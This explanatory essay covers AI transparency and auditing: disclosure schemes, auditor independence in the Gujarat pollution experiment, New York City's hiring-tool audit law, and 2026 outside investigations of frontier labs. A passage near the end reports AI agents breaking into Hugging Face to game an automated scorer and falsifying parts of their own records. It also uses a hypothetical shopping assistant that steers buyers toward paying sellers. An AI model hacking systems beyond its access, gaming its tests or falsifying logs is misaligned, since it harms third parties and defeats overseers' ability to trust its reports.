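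One of several proposals for what makers should disclose is *process-based transparency*, which means describing the steps they took. For example, Amsterdam's public register of algorithms has an entry for a system that estimated which homes people were illegally renting out to tourists. In April 2024 the entry described the type of model the city had used, how developers had tried to stop it from learning accidental details of its training data, and which software they would use to look for bias. But it didn't give the system's accuracy, so the same description could have fitted a system that was right 60% of the time or 99% of the time.

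*Outcome-based transparency* means reporting results. Many developers publish a *model card*, a standard document that states a model's intended use and performance, often with separate figures for different groups of people. Model cards fix the problem with Amsterdam's entry, but they tend to focus on accuracy and fairness between groups. They can leave out what the people around the system do, such as whether an official may overrule it or somebody can appeal. A model card for the shopping assistant might truthfully report that it describes 97% of products correctly for men and women alike without mentioning commission.

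Ganapini (2021), in *Transparency as design publicity*, summarises a proposal by Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò called *design publicity*. Makers would state the goals and values they designed into a system, how they translated these into mathematics, and how they tested whether the system achieves them. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò are sceptical of explanations that give only the change to the input that would have changed the result, because these don't show what justifies the rule. Ganapini would keep them as a way of catching faults.

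The translation into mathematics deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the same stated goal can be defined in ways that favour different products. Suppose the shopping company says that its assistant finds the "best buy". It could define this as the most years of use per pound. If the £31 kettle lasts five years and the £46 one lasts seven, the cheaper kettle is the best buy, with 0.161 years per pound against 0.152. Or the company could define the best buy as the product that shoppers are least likely to return. If they return 4% of the cheaper kettles and 3% of the more expensive ones, the more expensive kettle is the best buy. Both definitions are defensible, and the company may have chosen one because it favoured the sellers who pay. A reader who knew only that the assistant aims for the best buy couldn't question that choice.

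*Value-based transparency* extends this idea from the software to the staff and procedures around it. Makers would list the values they considered relevant, define each one, and turn it into a measurable requirement. They would then report how well the system meets each requirement over time and explain how they dealt with conflicts between values. The shopping company might list impartiality, define it as never letting commission affect a recommendation, and measure it by running two copies of the assistant with different sellers paying. With the figures used earlier, it would have to report a gap of 13 percentage points and explain why it had tolerated it.

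This would give the shopper much of what she wants, because it covers both what the makers were trying to do and how far they succeeded. But because the makers write the list, they can leave things out. A company that favoured paying sellers would be unlikely to list favouritism among its values. It would list helpfulness and report an excellent score. A reader might notice that impartiality was missing, but she couldn't tell whether the company had forgotten it or left it out on purpose. An auditor with access to the targets that managers actually used could find out by comparing them with the published list.

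### Who hires the auditor

Access and disclosure achieve little if the auditor would rather not find problems. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants had to commission an audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator.

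The system's rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification if its reports proved inaccurate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the estimated cost of doing the work at most plants, which suggests that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

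The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, called backchecks.
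- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported in 29% of audits that pollution was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Suppose that 40 of every 100 readings were actually within the limit and that auditors always reported those correctly. Auditors would then have reported 69 readings as within the limit under the old system, 42% of them falsely, compared with 46 under the reformed system, 13% of them falsely.

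Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed system, so the change didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Someone deciding whether to believe an auditor may learn more from knowing who can dismiss him than from knowing his qualifications.

The plants in the reformed system also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. An accurate audit of an AI system might have much less effect if nobody penalises the company for a bad result.

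The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the paper suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Still, a conflict of interest that corrupted measurements of smoke and waste water would probably also corrupt judgements about AI, which leave an auditor more room for interpretation.

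A regulator could adapt the reform to test shopping assistants. It could assign laboratories at random, pay them from a levy on companies, and have a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests on a stored copy of the same version. If each falsified result had a 20% chance of being checked, a laboratory that falsified ten would have an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰). Repeat checks would work for measurements of what an assistant does, but would be less effective for conclusions about what the company intended. A second auditor would have to read the same documents and interview the same staff, so he might catch a careless or corrupt first auditor but not a company that had misled them both.

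The market for auditing advanced AI may be especially prone to conflicts of interest because it has few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their income from a few large customers. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

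### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has tested whether a legal duty to audit is enough. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

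The audits compare only how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes, or how highly it scores them. If a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 30% of female ones, the *impact ratio* for women is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. The audits don't cover age or disability, or examine what the tool's makers were trying to achieve. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool could have had a ratio of 0.6 because of its training data, and a tool designed to exclude women could have had the same ratio.

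*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports, citing other researchers, that employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every audit that was public as of early November 2024 and collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer that hasn't published an audit may not use a tool the law covers. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency also struggled to identify violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI (100 Percent Bronx, 2025, a local blog). According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance business, the Comptroller's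 staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

An audit law therefore needs someone who can find out which systems exist and someone else to check the enforcers' work. The Comptroller's review in effect rechecked the regulator's work. Until such checks are routine, the lack of a published audit is weak evidence either way for a job applicant or a shopper.

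### Outside assessors in 2026

Audits of the most advanced AI systems are less settled than audits of hiring tools. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible.

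In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in led to an unusually detailed investigation, for which OpenAI invited in two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms under which they spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

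OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis. The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. These were too much to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of their own records, so even a complete log could not be fully trusted.

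The investigators did have some influence. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it twice invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. METR also says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

METR acknowledges worrying that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. METR didn't take a fee, but it needed OpenAI's goodwill to get access,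 which may be as strong a reason for tact as a fee would have been.

More access of this kind may follow. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators who work inside a company for months could see its ordinary decisions instead of material prepared for a visit. But these promises are voluntary, and their value will depend on whether the companies can choose the evaluators, withhold files from them or stop them from publishing.

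Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If each company may choose and pay its own auditor, it will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind on which chatbots run. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, so the company doesn't choose the assessor. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a company that refuses. The findings may not be published, because the Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets. The Commission can use these powers only to check whether a company is complying with the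 Act or to investigate large-scale risks. A £15 overcharge for a kettle is unlikely to count as a large-scale risk.

### Dangerous behaviour and the values behind a design

Most of these arrangements are meant to detect dangers, such as a model escaping from its test environment or helping somebody carry out a cyberattack. Whose interests a system serves is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. A shopping assistant may be unable to hack anyone and still favour the sellers who pay. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved dangerously, but it would be absurd to infer that OpenAI had designed them to do it.

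METR could establish a good deal about the agents' aims. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the agents as breaking in to steal the answers to their test. From their messages and written reasoning, METR concluded that their main aim was to understand how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The messages and reasoning are much better evidence of that aim than behaviour alone would have been.

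The findings from the six-day visit reveal little about OpenAI's values. To judge those, an investigator would want to know what the training had rewarded, how the company had responded to earlier warnings and what it changed afterwards. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. There may have been good practical reasons for this in such a short visit, but it excluded the evidence that would have revealed the most about the company.

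According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would try to find the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and work out how training and deployment produced them. This would connect an agent's aim to choices that people made, but more work would be needed to learn whether those people wanted the result, overlooked it or accepted it to achieve something else.

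The same limit appears in what auditors are asked to look for. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse of a system;
- behaviour that developers and users did not intend;
- theft of models or data, and other failures of security;
- social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

An assistant that steers shoppers as its makers planned doesn't clearly fit any of them. The last is the closest, since a company may profit from a user's dependence. But according to the same paper, California's and New York's laws on advanced AI don't include it.

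The public may not notice these limits. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in accounting, where people think an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise less. A shopper who reads that her AI assistant has passed an independent audit could similarly overestimate what the audit covered if the auditor checked only whether the assistant would help with a cyberattack.

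To answer her actual question, an auditor would have to combine the kinds of evidence in the first table. By running two copies of the system, each with a different seller paying commission, he could show almost beyond doubt that commission sways the advice. He might also find in the training records, with less certainty, that the bias came from raters who liked enthusiastic answers. If he found a message in which a manager noticed the bias and told the engineers to leave it alone, he could report that the company had knowingly kept it. Without such a message, he could report only that he hadn't found one, because a manager who wanted the bias might have avoided writing it down.
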